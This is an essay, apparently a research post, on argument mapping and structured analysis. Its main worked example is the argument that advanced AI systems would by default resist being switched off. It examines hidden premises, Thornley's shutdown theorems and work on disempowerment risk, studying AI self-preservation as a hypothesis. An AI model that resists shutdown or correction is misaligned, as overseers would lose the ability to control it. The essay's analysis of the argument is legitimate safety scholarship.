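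One failure was "candidate compression", in which a model narrows its list of hypotheses on the way to the final answer. This is a bad sign for techniques meant to broaden people's thinking. A model that works through several steps may discard an unusual idea early and never return to it.

The reliability of these ratings is uncertain. Human experts who judged 1,500 comparisons ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge model, but they agreed with it much less on biomedical cases than on financial ones. The results are also mixed, so a structured procedure that helped an older model may not help a new one. Anyone using such a procedure should compare it with simply asking the model for its best answer.

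### The defence from transparency and coverage

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer wrote that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, and he argued in a 2009 lecture that researchers should instead judge the techniques by the quality of the analysis. On this view, a table is useful because it records how analysts reached their conclusion. Colleagues who disagree can find the cell where their scores differ and discuss it. The techniques should also make analysts consider possibilities they would otherwise miss.

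This defence is reasonable, but it drops part of the original claim. According to the chapter on ACH, the method also "increases the odds of getting the right answer", and the experiments provide little support for that.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND study, reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports. Only 18 of the 63 mentioned using a structured technique, but those 18 discussed a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. This does not show that the techniques caused the difference, because analysts may have chosen to use them on questions that already had many possible outcomes. The trial with the tribes could not properly test whether ACH helps analysts consider more hypotheses, because it gave them all four at the start. Mandel and colleagues argue that if ACH fails on a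 neat problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a messy one. I would not accept this argument, because people are most likely to overlook a hypothesis when the problem is messy.

The evidence on transparency is worse. In the trial, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Anyone who later checked those tables to see what had persuaded the analysts would have been misled. Artner and colleagues also found that the reports did not always make clear the assumptions and logic behind the techniques.

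### Questions that never resolve

The most important lesson for argument mapping is probably that people can get better at judging individual pieces of evidence without getting better at judging the whole question. A team could rate every argument unit for and against the shutdown argument well, then reach a bad verdict by counting how many objections each side had. Tables of pros and cons can also lead to this mistake.

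The check that probabilities add up can also be used on conceptual alignment questions, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI systems will by default resist shutdown and a 60% chance that they won't, at least one of those numbers needs to change. The check doesn't reveal which one, and a consistent set of probabilities can still be badly wrong.

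Averaging is less certain to help. It removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. The British analysts worked separately on a problem none of them had seen before. Alignment researchers have often read the same essays and discussed them with each other, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Bayes' rule is also harder to apply. The analysts knew how large each tribe was, but nobody can count how many advanced AI systems have resisted shutdown. Researchers can still choose a prior, but they may disagree about it as much as they disagree about the conclusion. It is also unclear what number to enter in the table for an argument. Field hospitals are evidence of an attack because they are more common before attacks than during exercises. Whether a premise about goals supports a conclusion about shutdown does not depend in the same way on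 how AI systems behave. An ACH table therefore suits the empirical evidence on a question, such as the results of shutdown experiments, better than it suits the philosophical arguments.

ACH also works best when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Hypotheses about conceptual questions rarely start out that way. "Advanced AI systems will resist shutdown" and "developers can train AI systems to accept shutdown" seem to conflict, but both could be true if the first is about what happens by default. Noticing this new distinction would be progress, and people have a chance to do so in step 4 of ACH, when they reword their hypotheses. The trial with the tribes could not measure whether people notice such distinctions, because the experimenters had already fixed the hypotheses.

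Step 8 needs the most adaptation. An analyst who thinks the troops are on an exercise can name events they would expect to see within a month if that were wrong. There may be no similar events to look for when the question is what a goal is, but researchers can still write down in advance which premises they regard as cruxes.

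## Drawing a philosophical argument as a map

Researchers can't name their cruxes until they have written out the premises, and philosophical arguments often leave some premises unstated. Mapping the shutdown argument by hand reveals at least three premises that its usual versions leave out. It also shows that the word "goal" may change meaning partway through. Maps are good at exposing missing premises but worse at recording a shift in meaning, although there is a workaround.

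### Where the shutdown argument comes from

In March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told a conference that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. The robot would try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while off (transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). The talk defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however its designers built it. Omohundro later condensed the argument to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) and reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to friends.

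The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, including staying in existence, because they are useful for almost any final goal. But he is fairly cautious about staying in existence. The reasoning applies to goals that extend some way into the future, and a program that can copy itself may not aim to preserve any particular copy.

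The claim about shutdown is also part of a larger argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), it is mainly used there to answer the objection that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. The same claim can therefore be at the top of one map and near the bottom of another, so it helps to decide which question a map should answer before drawing it.

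### From prose to boxes

A short version of the argument in prose might read:

> Advanced AI systems will be agents with goals, so by default they will resist being switched off. After all, an agent with a goal takes the action it expects to serve the goal best, and staying on serves nearly every goal better than being switched off.

The procedure in *Some Benefits and Limitations of Modern Argument Map Representation* (Rathkopf, 2024) starts by identifying the conclusion, which is in the middle of this passage and becomes C2 on the map below. Each of the other claims gets its own box (P1, P2 and P3). The map leaves out words like "so" and "after all", and replaces "they" with "advanced AI systems" so that the box containing it makes sense by itself.

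The next step is to group the premises that depend on each other, as P1 and P2 do. Together they support C1, the unstated general claim that an agent with nearly any goal will resist being switched off. Neither premise is about advanced AI, so C1 supports C2 only in combination with P3.

The next step is to add hidden premises. Rathkopf requires every argument unit to have at least two premises, mainly to make people look for one that the author left out. Stating a hidden premise also lets critics object to a specific claim rather than to the inference. Suppose someone argues that the US National Security Agency should monitor everyone's digital communications because this is the best way to prevent terrorism. A critic might say that the conclusion doesn't follow, since security policy has other aims too. Rathkopf would add the missing premise, that the government should choose whichever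 policy best prevents terrorism, and put the critic's objection underneath it.

The full map has two hidden premises, H1 and H2.

```
                  +--------------------------------------+
                  | C2. Advanced AI systems will by      |
                  | default resist being switched off.   |
                  +--------------------------------------+
                                      |
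                                  supports
                                      |
            +-------------------------+-------------------------+
            |                         |                         |
+----------------------+  +----------------------+  +----------------------+
| P3. Advanced AI      |  | C1. An agent with    |  | H2. Training gives   |
| systems will be      |  | nearly any goal will |  | systems goals that   |
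| agents with goals.   |  | resist being         |  | resemble a random    |
|                      |  | switched off.        |  | draw from all goals. |
+----------------------+  +----------------------+  +----------------------+
                                      |
                                  supports
                                      |
            +-------------------------+-------------------------+
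            |                         |                         |
+----------------------+  +----------------------+  +----------------------+
| P1. An agent with a  |  | P2. Under nearly     |  | H1. When staying on  |
| goal takes the       |  | every goal, being    |  | is better, the agent |
| action it expects to |  | switched off serves  |  | knows it and can     |
| serve the goal best. |  | the goal worse than  |  | resist at a price    |
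|                      |  | staying on.          |  | worth paying.        |
+----------------------+  +----------------------+  +----------------------+
```

### Testing the lower unit

Rathkopf gives a two-step test for each unit. The first step is to try to think of a situation in which all the premises are true and the target claim is false. If there isn't one, or if every such situation is too far-fetched to matter, the inference is sound. The second step is to ask whether the premises are likely to be true. This step skips any premise that has its own support on the map, because testing the unit below will reveal any problem with that premise, and the same flaw shouldn't be counted twice.

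Without H1, the lower unit fails step one. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. Resistance might also not be worth the effort, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Divergence*: a billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

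People sometimes reply that resisting would have very little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's goals. However, one of Thornley's theorems supports H1. Under certain conditions, an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. An agent with no patience at all would be nearly useless. But the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will try to prevent the button press or cause it, and some agents would give up part of their goal to get the button pressed.

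P2 is more controversial. Gallow tests it by taking "nearly every goal" literally. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and randomly assigns a number to how much she wants each way the world could turn out, without favouring any outcome over another. For any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only choice is whether to allow or prevent a shutdown, the probability that she prefers to prevent it is one half, much lower than "nearly every goal" implies.

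An agent that stays on can make further choices, though, which makes it more likely to prefer staying on. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best for a randomly chosen goal, so she will probably wait. Shutdown looks much like taking the first prize, because it rules out everything else she might have done.

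Gallow accepts that random goals favour keeping options open, but denies that this amounts to favouring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so she is more likely to play. The case shows that P2 depends on the agent's situation as well as its goals, though it seems contrived, since a system that is off usually has fewer options than one that is on. Gallow also finds that random goals often favour preserving one's current goals, so Sia may well resist a shutdown meant to change her goals. C1 would be easier to defend if it covered only such shutdowns.

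### An agent that doesn't mind

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that pursues a goal but has no preference about when people shut it down. If it wants paperclips, it always chooses the life with more paperclips when two possible lives are the same length. When one is longer, it chooses at random, however many more paperclips the longer one contains. It therefore has no reason to give up anything for a longer life, and Thornley argues that it will not resist shutdown.

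This case refutes one of the premises, so it isn't a counterexample to the lower unit. If the agent's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, P1 is false, because the agent sometimes passes up the action that would produce the most. If its goal is only to have as many as possible in a life of any given length, P1 is true, but P2 is false for that goal, because a longer life doesn't serve it better.

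Either way, the example exposes another hidden premise, which philosophers call completeness. Roughly, this means that an agent can compare any two outcomes, so if it has no preference between them, even a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Thornley's earlier paper proves that completeness, together with two other conditions, limits how often an agent can lack a preference between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent looks for facts, can find anywhere from none to five in a life of either length, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences meet all three conditions, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer one length or the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

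It is unclear how widely this objection applies. Thornley reports that a training method based on the idea worked well on simple agents, but that doesn't show it would work on advanced ones. And C2 is a claim about what happens by default, so it might still be true even if a special training method prevents resistance.

The example also shows that the two-step test finds a hidden premise only if somebody thinks of the right situation, and it took a specialist to think of this agent. Unlike a theorem, a map doesn't have to list every condition its argument depends on.

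### Do trained goals resemble a random draw?

The upper unit also fails step one unless it includes H2. Suppose 99% of all possible goals would make an agent resist shutdown, and advanced AI systems will have goals. Developers might still give every system one of the remaining 1%. Similarly, nearly every possible arrangement of letters is gibberish, but we can't infer that the next book we open in a library will be, because authors don't choose letters at random.

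Developers don't choose goals at random either. Gallow considers the objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Gallow calls the objection fair but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Bostrom also treats the reasoning about nearly all goals as only one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. Another is to ask what goals its designers want it to have, assuming they are able to build them in.

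Thornley (2025) lists reasons to fear that developers will fail to give an AI system the goal they intend. They may reward the wrong behaviour, the system may learn the wrong goal even if they reward the right behaviour, and they can't check what it has learned. It might even start working against them during training. These are good reasons to doubt that a system will have exactly the intended goal, but they don't show that its goal will be anything like a random draw, because it could still be close to the intended one.

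*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests a weaker premise. If most possible goals would lead an agent to do something, developers about to deploy a system shouldn't be extremely confident that the system won't do it. If this premise replaces H2, the argument shows only that nobody can safely rule out resistance to shutdown. That conclusion is different from C2, though it may be enough to justify precautions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument needs substantial extra premises to support what the paper calls "Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty".

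H2 is a good candidate for a crux because someone who gives it up must either find another reason to expect resistance or accept the weaker conclusion.

### What makes a map useful

Rathkopf attributes the usefulness of maps to four properties. One is uniformity, which means that every unit has the same structure, so the same test works on all of them. Another is what he calls informational encapsulation, which means that each unit contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Someone testing the upper unit can assume that C1 is true and ignore the lower one. An ordinary inference rarely has more than four or five premises, so the reader rarely has to think about more than six claims at a time.

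The third is that maps are trees, in which each box leads upwards by a single path. If P2 is false, C1 loses its support, and so does C2, unless a separate branch supports it. Something like the "Empirical Argument" in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* could provide one, although that paper says the argument needs substantially more evidence. Finally, maps scale well, because a reader can quickly see which claims are close to the conclusion and which rest on much further argument.

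Rathkopf derives these benefits from the design of the maps and did not measure whether readers get them. The benefits also depend on the map being good. Without H2, the test would still have worked on the upper unit, but only for a reader who thought about how training selects goals.

### Four kinds of argument that map badly

A *reductio ad absurdum* assumes a claim, derives a contradiction from it, and concludes that the claim is false. In Rathkopf's example, if time travel were possible, someone called Destiny could go back to 1960 and kill her grandfather, but then she would never have existed to do it. This is hard to map because the box after the two contradictory claims has to state that they contradict each other. That statement is true whether or not anything below it is, so the lower boxes don't support it in the usual way. Rathkopf suggests drawing one map that leads to the contradiction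 and another that explains what follows from it. Often it is easier to rephrase the argument: if time travel were possible, Destiny could kill her grandfather, but she can't, so it isn't.

A logical analogy attacks an argument by presenting another with the same structure and an absurd conclusion. The philosopher Harry Gensler argued that people who consistently thought abortion was normally permissible would have to consent to having been aborted themselves. Bryan Wilson replied that the same reasoning would count against contraception. The comparison with the library is also a logical analogy. A reader has to hold both arguments in mind to see that they match, so Rathkopf uses three maps, one for each argument and one for the comparison.

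A map omits much of a mathematical argument. For example, to find the distance from a top corner of a room to the opposite bottom corner, it helps to draw two right-angled triangles and apply Pythagoras' theorem twice. A map of the algebra leaves out the drawing and the meanings of the letters. Rathkopf has no fix for this and recommends setting out such arguments line by line. For Thornley's theorems, it would be sensible to put each result and its conditions in one box and leave the proof outside the map.

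The remaining kind is the charge of equivocation, which is that an argument only seems to work because a word changes its meaning. Rathkopf's example is the claim that evolution is a "theory" and that mere theories can't explain anything. Scientists who call evolution a theory mean that it is an account of what causes the evidence, but only theories in the sense of speculative guesses fail to explain.

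Rathkopf traces all four difficulties to the same cause, the step from using words to talking about them. "Paris is large" is about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about a word. A map works best when every box is about the world. Once a box is about another claim, the reader has to look at both, so the box is no longer encapsulated. This explanation fits equivocation very well but mathematics less well, because a map of the room would still lack the picture of the triangles, and a picture is not a statement about words. Rathkopf adds that the problems mainly affect people who evaluate a finished map, and that trying to draw one is probably still worthwhile.

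### What "goal" means

The shutdown argument could also be accused of equivocating on the word "goal". In a strict sense, an agent has a goal if it considers everything it could do and takes the action it expects to serve that goal best. In a loose sense, a system has a goal if it carries out some task competently. A chess program has the goal of winning in the loose sense, even if it only ever considers chess moves.

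| | Strict sense | Loose sense |
|---|---|---|
| P1: an agent with a goal takes the action it expects to serve the goal best | True by definition | Often false |
| P3: advanced AI systems will be agents with goals | Needs an argument | Easy to accept |

Critics have made similar charges in print. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says it is unclear whether the "goal-directedness" that economic pressure favours is the kind that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* finds two meanings of "intelligence" in the premises of a related argument. The word "serve" in P1 and P2 is also suspect. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and "serve" is as vague as "promote".

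The charge is hard to draw because P1 and P3 are in different units. A reader who tests the upper unit alone naturally reads "goal" the same way in C1 and P3 and accepts the inference. Only the lower unit shows that C1 needs the strict sense. Each unit can therefore pass the test even though the whole argument fails.

One way to record the objection is to add a hidden premise to the upper unit, "'Goal' means the same in C1 and P3", and place the objection under it. This is accurate, but the premise is about words, and a reader has to go back to P1 to judge it. Another way is to draw the whole map twice, once for each meaning. One map then has an objection to P1 and the other has an objection to P3, and both objections are about the world. But neither map shows that the original argument confused the two meanings.

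A better solution is probably to stop using "goal" for both and split P3 into two claims:

- P3a. Advanced AI systems will carry out tasks competently.
- P3b. Systems that carry out tasks competently will come to choose, from everything they could do, whatever serves the task best.

None of the boxes is now about words, and the disagreement has moved to P3b, which people can argue about directly. Omohundro's talk contains an argument for something like P3b. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste its resources travelling in circles, and others could exploit it. A system that can improve itself would have reason to remove such flaws until it behaved like a perfectly rational agent. Thornley (2025) disputes part of this reasoning, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to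 it, without completing its preferences. Finding the ambiguity has produced a new distinction and a possible crux, which are both marks of progress. But the map was only useful once somebody had noticed that the word might have two meanings.

### Toulmin's alternative

The maps so far have only two kinds of statement, premises and conclusions, and many boxes are both. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave statements six different roles. The shutdown argument, applied to one particular system, might fill them like this:

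| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | This system will resist shutdown. |
| Data | Gives the facts behind it | It is pursuing a goal that will take years. |
| Warrant | Says why those facts support the claim | Agents with long-term goals resist shutdown. |
| Backing | Gives grounds for the warrant | An agent that is off can't work towards its goal. |
| Qualifier | Says how strong the claim is | Presumably |
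| Rebuttal | Names exceptions | Unless its developers trained it not to mind. |

Toulmin's scheme is better for a single step that has exceptions. C2 is the claim that systems will resist shutdown "by default". Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of AI drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In Toulmin's terms, this is a general claim with a rebuttal attached. On a premise-and-conclusion map, "by default" is easy to miss inside the box, so a method for training systems to accept shutdown can look like a refutation of C2 when it is one of the exceptions C2 allows. Toulmin's scheme also requires people to state a warrant, which explains why the facts support the claim. H2 had been left unstated in that part of the argument.

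Premise-and-conclusion maps are better for long arguments. C1 is the conclusion of one unit and a premise of the next, and the same test works on both units. With six roles, people also have to decide which role each statement plays, and they may disagree. One person could label P2 a warrant and another could label it backing, even if they believe the same things about AI. James Freeman, who developed the simpler kind of map, argued that it can represent a wider variety of arguments. Rathkopf agrees but thinks this generality has a drawback.

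For most conceptual questions, a premise-and-conclusion map seems the better place to start, because the arguments have many steps. If people disagree about one step and keep raising exceptions, they can set out that step in Toulmin's six roles, then use what they learn to add premises to the map or make its wording more careful.

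## Earlier attempts to map large disputes

The shutdown argument fits on a small map, but it belongs to a much larger dispute about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Several groups have tried to map disputes of that size by hand. They showed that it can be done, though it sometimes took hundreds or thousands of hours. There is little evidence that the maps helped anyone reason or decide better. Language models can now do much of the labour, but this neither makes people want to use a map nor settles how much weight each argument deserves.

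| Project | Size | Labour | Intended users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah's diagram, 2019 | 15 key hypotheses about AI alignment | Two authors, with comments from eight others | Alignment researchers | A reader found a missing crux |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), 2021 | Models of influential arguments about AI risk | An estimated 200 to 400 expert-hours per model | AI researchers and policy experts | Numerical models that soon went out of date |
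| The Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon debate | 5,862 items from over 5,000 references | About 8,000 hours | People outside the dispute | Unfinished when the grant ran out |
| Leverage Research's trials, early 2010s | Broad questions, such as whether the world needs saving | Highly skilled contributors | The people who disagreed | Rejected for falling short of a very high bar |

### Two maps of the AI risk debate

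Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram to help alignment researchers find out where they disagreed. One hypothesis on it is that the first artificial general intelligence, a system that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant mental work, will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Another is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Arrows connect the hypotheses to possible disasters and to the kinds of research that make sense if the hypotheses are true.

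The diagram came with the caveats that it doesn't break any argument down completely, leaves out important premises that people in AI safety rarely dispute, and covers only the part of the field that interested its authors. An arrow means only that one claim is some evidence for another. The diagram is therefore closer to a list of likely cruxes than to the map of the shutdown argument, where a reader can test each unit for missing premises.

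Readers' questions revealed two more limits. One reader asked about an arrow, and the author who replied was no longer certain why it was there, because nobody had written the reason down. The author also declined to add a different arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget", so a missing arrow could mean either that two claims are unrelated or that there wasn't room. But another reader noticed that the diagram left out the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default, and the author agreed that this was a real crux. Locating a crux is one of the marks of progress, and the shared diagram seems to have helped the reader find this one.

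The diagram did less to clarify the word "goal". It describes goal-directed behaviour partly as behaviour that acquires power and resources. If that is what the term means, we should expect goal-directed systems to resist shutdown, and the main question is whether advanced AI will be goal-directed in this sense. Cottier and Shah acknowledged that nobody had formalised the idea and said the debate needed a clearer account of it.

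David Manheim and colleagues went further in MTAIR by adding probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, describes their method. They broke an argument into claims and used expert interviews and published work to estimate how likely each one was. They then connected the claims in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that lead into it. This let them change one probability and see how much the probability of the conclusion changed. If raising a claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.7 makes hardly any difference, that claim isn't a crux, and people can stop arguing about it.

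The chapter credits MTAIR with showing that some disagreements disappear once people say which probabilities they have in mind, though it gives no example. It also lists serious drawbacks. New research made the models out of date, and updating one meant rebuilding most of it. Each model represented a single worldview. Readers needed specialist software, Analytica, so the experts whose arguments were in the models often couldn't work with them directly. The chapter's author went on to build an automated successor and so had a reason to stress the difficulties of working by hand, but these complaints are plausible.

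Numbers also make some mistakes easier to catch. The chapter lists six probabilities from an argument by Carlsmith about AI catastrophe and puts the combined risk at about 5%. Their product is 6.4%, so at least one figure is probably wrong or loosely rounded. Readers couldn't check this if the premises were only described as "likely" or "fairly likely".

### 8,000 hours on one power station

The Society Library, a nonprofit, made a far larger map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Researchers collected arguments, claims and evidence from sources as varied as seismic safety hearings and activists' TikTok videos. In a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, the nonprofit's founder says they spent an average of about 80 minutes on each item, and that the whole project would have taken one person roughly four years of full-time work (Joyce, in *Your Attempt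 To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*). The whole map is too big to fit on a screen.

Much of this effort went into finding existing evidence. Joyce emphasises the value of finding, in an obscure government archive, a document that bears on one of the sub-questions. Such searches help less with conceptual questions. An archived earthquake survey might change someone's mind about Diablo Canyon, but there is no comparable measurement of what a goal is. A map of the shutdown argument would need fewer sources and more work on each inference.

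### Leverage's search for consensus

Leverage Research began in 2011 and studied, among other things, how to help people reach agreement. It tried argument mapping early on and published a discouraging report in 2020. According to Durland's *Response to Leverage’s research report on “argument mapping”*, the researchers emphasised formal logic, in which the premises must guarantee the conclusion. To count as a success, the method had to bring a 10- to 100-fold improvement for groups trying to reach consensus. The researchers also concluded that good maps require highly skilled contributors. An addendum from December 2020 said in effect that no newer tool had succeeded either.

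Durland, who admits to partly skimming the report, thinks it leaves readers too pessimistic about mapping. Durland considers formal logic a poor choice of method and "Whether the world needs saving" a poor choice of question. The report also never mentions Kialo, a debate website that Durland regards as one of the most successful mapping platforms. Durland thinks even a 10% improvement in consensus or research productivity on important questions about AI would be enormously valuable.

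Durland seems right that the bar was strange. If success means settling more disagreements, a group that already settles more than one in ten can't improve tenfold. But whether a 10% improvement is enough depends on how long the map takes to build. At MTAIR's estimated 200 to 400 hours per model, a map that made researchers 10% more productive would save as much time as it took to build only after they had done 2,000 to 4,000 hours of work on the question. Much smaller improvements would be worthwhile if maps took less time to build.

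Leverage itself adopted a method that missed the bar. *Enhanced Discourse Norms* (Anders, 2021) reports that when an argument got stuck, it often helped to ask how the other person had arrived at their view. Anders, who founded Leverage, thought this was unlikely to improve consensus by more than 2 to 5 times. Even so, 10 to 15 people learned to do it well, and most of them kept using it for years. A stricter version required both speakers to explain the thinking behind everything they said, and they gave up after a few exchanges because it was cumbersome and not useful. Mapping may face the same problem if people have to map every remark instead of drawing a map only when they are stuck.

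This is weak evidence, because Anders kept no record of what people said in these first experiments and judged the method largely by whether they kept using it. *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (Kaufman, 2022) argues that Leverage's psychology research became so cut off from outsiders that the group couldn't tell whether its findings were new or valuable. If so, Leverage's rejection of argument mapping deserves no more trust than the methods it adopted.

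### Do disagreements turn on false premises?

Alexander runs a grants programme and often receives proposals to "solve debate". *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026) explains why he always turns them down. One reason is that mapping is supposed to expose false premises and fallacies, but people rarely disagree because of either. Even the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones seldom makes a specific false claim. Most people who do rely on one will drop it if they have to and argue on other grounds. Fallacies can also be informative. Dismissing Jones's claims because he is a known liar is technically fallacious, but his record is a useful guide for someone who hasn't looked into the claims.

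Alexander's best example is a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The panel came closest to an answer when it suggested that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion (rapid, runaway growth in AI capabilities), while others don't really trust theoretical arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither position depends on a factual error. Joyce concedes that real cruxes are usually about how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

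The shutdown argument only partly fits this description. Mapping it exposed the hidden premise that training gives AI systems goals that resemble a random draw. Someone who had accepted the argument without noticing that premise would have good reason to reconsider. But people who see the premise can still disagree about how far to trust theoretical reasons for expecting training to go wrong, and Alexander's point applies to that disagreement.

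A map can at least show that the disagreement is about how much weight to give each kind of reasoning. MTAIR's demonstration model had one part for detailed reasoning about how AI might cause a catastrophe and another for rougher comparisons, such as how often new technologies have transformed the world. A further part combined the two. Suppose the detailed reasoning gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and the comparisons give 2%. Someone who gives the detailed reasoning 80% of the weight ends up at about 32%, and someone who gives it 20% ends up at about 10%. If they agreed about everything else on the map, they would know exactly what to argue about next. That is progress, but the map would not show which weight is right.

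### Do the diagrams mislead?

Alexander also thinks that the diagrams are harmful in themselves. Suppose someone argues that lockdowns during the COVID pandemic were bad because they hurt the economy. Even if they did, people can't conclude that a specific lockdown was bad until they know how large the damage was and how it compares with the benefits. They also need a moral theory to make the comparison, and anyone who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds will say that the comparison misses the point. A diagram with two circles and an arrow hides all this. More circles help a little, but Alexander thinks they still make a matter of probability look like a strict deduction, and encourage people to attack one link and claim to have refuted the whole argument.

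Joyce replies that the map is made up of these further questions. Each one has its own place, with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library also uses more than 20 kinds of connection, including "presupposes" and "makes less probable", so its arrows don't all mean "therefore".

Joyce has the stronger argument about strict deductions. The objection applies to Leverage's use of formal logic, but Cottier and Shah said that their arrows were only soft relations, and MTAIR used probabilities throughout. But a map can contain every relevant consideration and still leave readers unable to tell which ones matter, especially when it has 5,862 items. Joyce hopes that people will eventually run calculations over such maps to weigh the options, but the Society Library is still looking for money to work on this.

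They also disagree about memory. Alexander suspects that maps help only people with poor working memory who hate holding a whole argument in their heads. Joyce answers that nobody can hold a thousand-part argument in their head, which is why people invented writing. This is true, but it supports essays and outlines as much as diagrams. So do Joyce's historical examples, such as Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, which arranges theology into objections and replies and has lasted for centuries as prose.

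### Who wants a map?

Alexander's remaining objection is that nobody will use these tools. He argues that an app for arguing needs enough users that anyone who wants an argument can quickly find an opponent. He also says people don't go online looking for careful arguments; they take potshots, and an argument sometimes follows. Even he would rather write a post and have everyone agree with it.

Joyce accepts this about people who are arguing but says maps are for everyone else. A city council member may have to vote tomorrow on an issue that would take thousands of hours to research. Joyce compares a map to the record of a trial, which is useful to judges and law students even if the lawyers never look at it again. Durland makes a similar point against Leverage, which measured agreement among the participants. People who have staked their reputations on a view may never change their minds,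 but an undecided funder could use a map to check whether they answered a particular objection. They might also argue more honestly if they knew the funder could check.

Joyce has some evidence of demand. A mediator asked the Society Library to help cities with ballot decisions, a senator and a think tank asked it which policy to pass, and OpenAI's policy team asked for maps. Joyce doesn't report whether these requests led to better decisions. Joyce also says the organisation was never trying to sell the maps themselves. Clients can have a report or a chatbot instead, with the map as a record of the research behind it. This is a sensible way to get people to use the work, but the map protects them from mistakes only if somebody checks it.

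Alignment researchers are harder to serve in this way because they are usually both the arguers and the audience on their own questions. Cottier and Shah made their diagram for these researchers. It attracted some thoughtful comments, and one reader began adapting it to analyse technology companies, but this falls far short of regular use. Researchers also get more credit for a persuasive essay than for adding an objection to somebody else's map. Funders and newcomers to the field fit Joyce's description better.

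### What cheaper labour changes

Automation largely removes the objection that mapping takes too much labour. In *Discourse Integrity Map Project*, Pateman-Brown (2026) used an automated process to extract 456 claims from 17 debates about wealth taxes and group them into 37 positions. Joyce says the Society Library now builds maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon map. At the old pace, a map that large would have taken one person about 40 years. Automation also helps with two of MTAIR's problems, because a team can redraw a map when new research appears and make a separate one for each worldview.

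Checking the result still takes a lot of time. A map ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one would have nearly 59,000 items. At five minutes per item, a person would need about 4,900 hours to check them all, more than half the time it took to make the original map by hand. For a conceptual question, it would probably be better to map one argument thoroughly and check every line than to collect everything anyone has said about AI risk.

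Language models may also reduce the demand for maps, since the council member can now ask a chatbot about the power station and get an answer in seconds. Joyce objects that people using a chatbot don't know what they haven't asked about, whereas a map shows them the whole debate. But Joyce expects this to change, and says the Society Library will have accomplished its mission if language models can one day do the whole inquiry reliably and in a way that people can audit.

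## Extracting a map from text with a language model

A language model can turn an essay into a draft map within minutes. The best models are fairly good at classifying a sentence as supporting or opposing a position. They are much worse at marking where an argument begins and ends in raw text, or at writing a step that the text leaves out. These errors add up, so a sizable machine-made map probably contains at least one mistake, and someone has to check it against the text.

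### The four tasks

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the relations between them. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three tasks: finding the parts of a text that contain arguments, labelling them as claims or premises, and working out which ones support or attack which. Mapping a philosophical argument requires a fourth task, supplying what the author left unstated. The short prose version of the shutdown argument illustrates all four tasks.

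| Task | Result for the shutdown argument |
|---|---|
| Find the claims | Four claims, without linking words such as "so" and "after all" |
| Label their roles | One conclusion (AI systems will by default resist being switched off) and three premises |
| Link them | Two premises about agents work together, and the premise that AI systems will be agents with goals connects them to the conclusion |
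| Supply what is unstated | A general claim about agents in the middle, and two hidden premises |

The first task gets the least attention, although everything else depends on it. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems start from text that somebody has already divided into claims. Researchers have made good progress on linking claims in such text, but a good score on it doesn't show how well a system would do with a raw essay. A system that misses a premise at the start can't link it to anything later.

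### How researchers score a map

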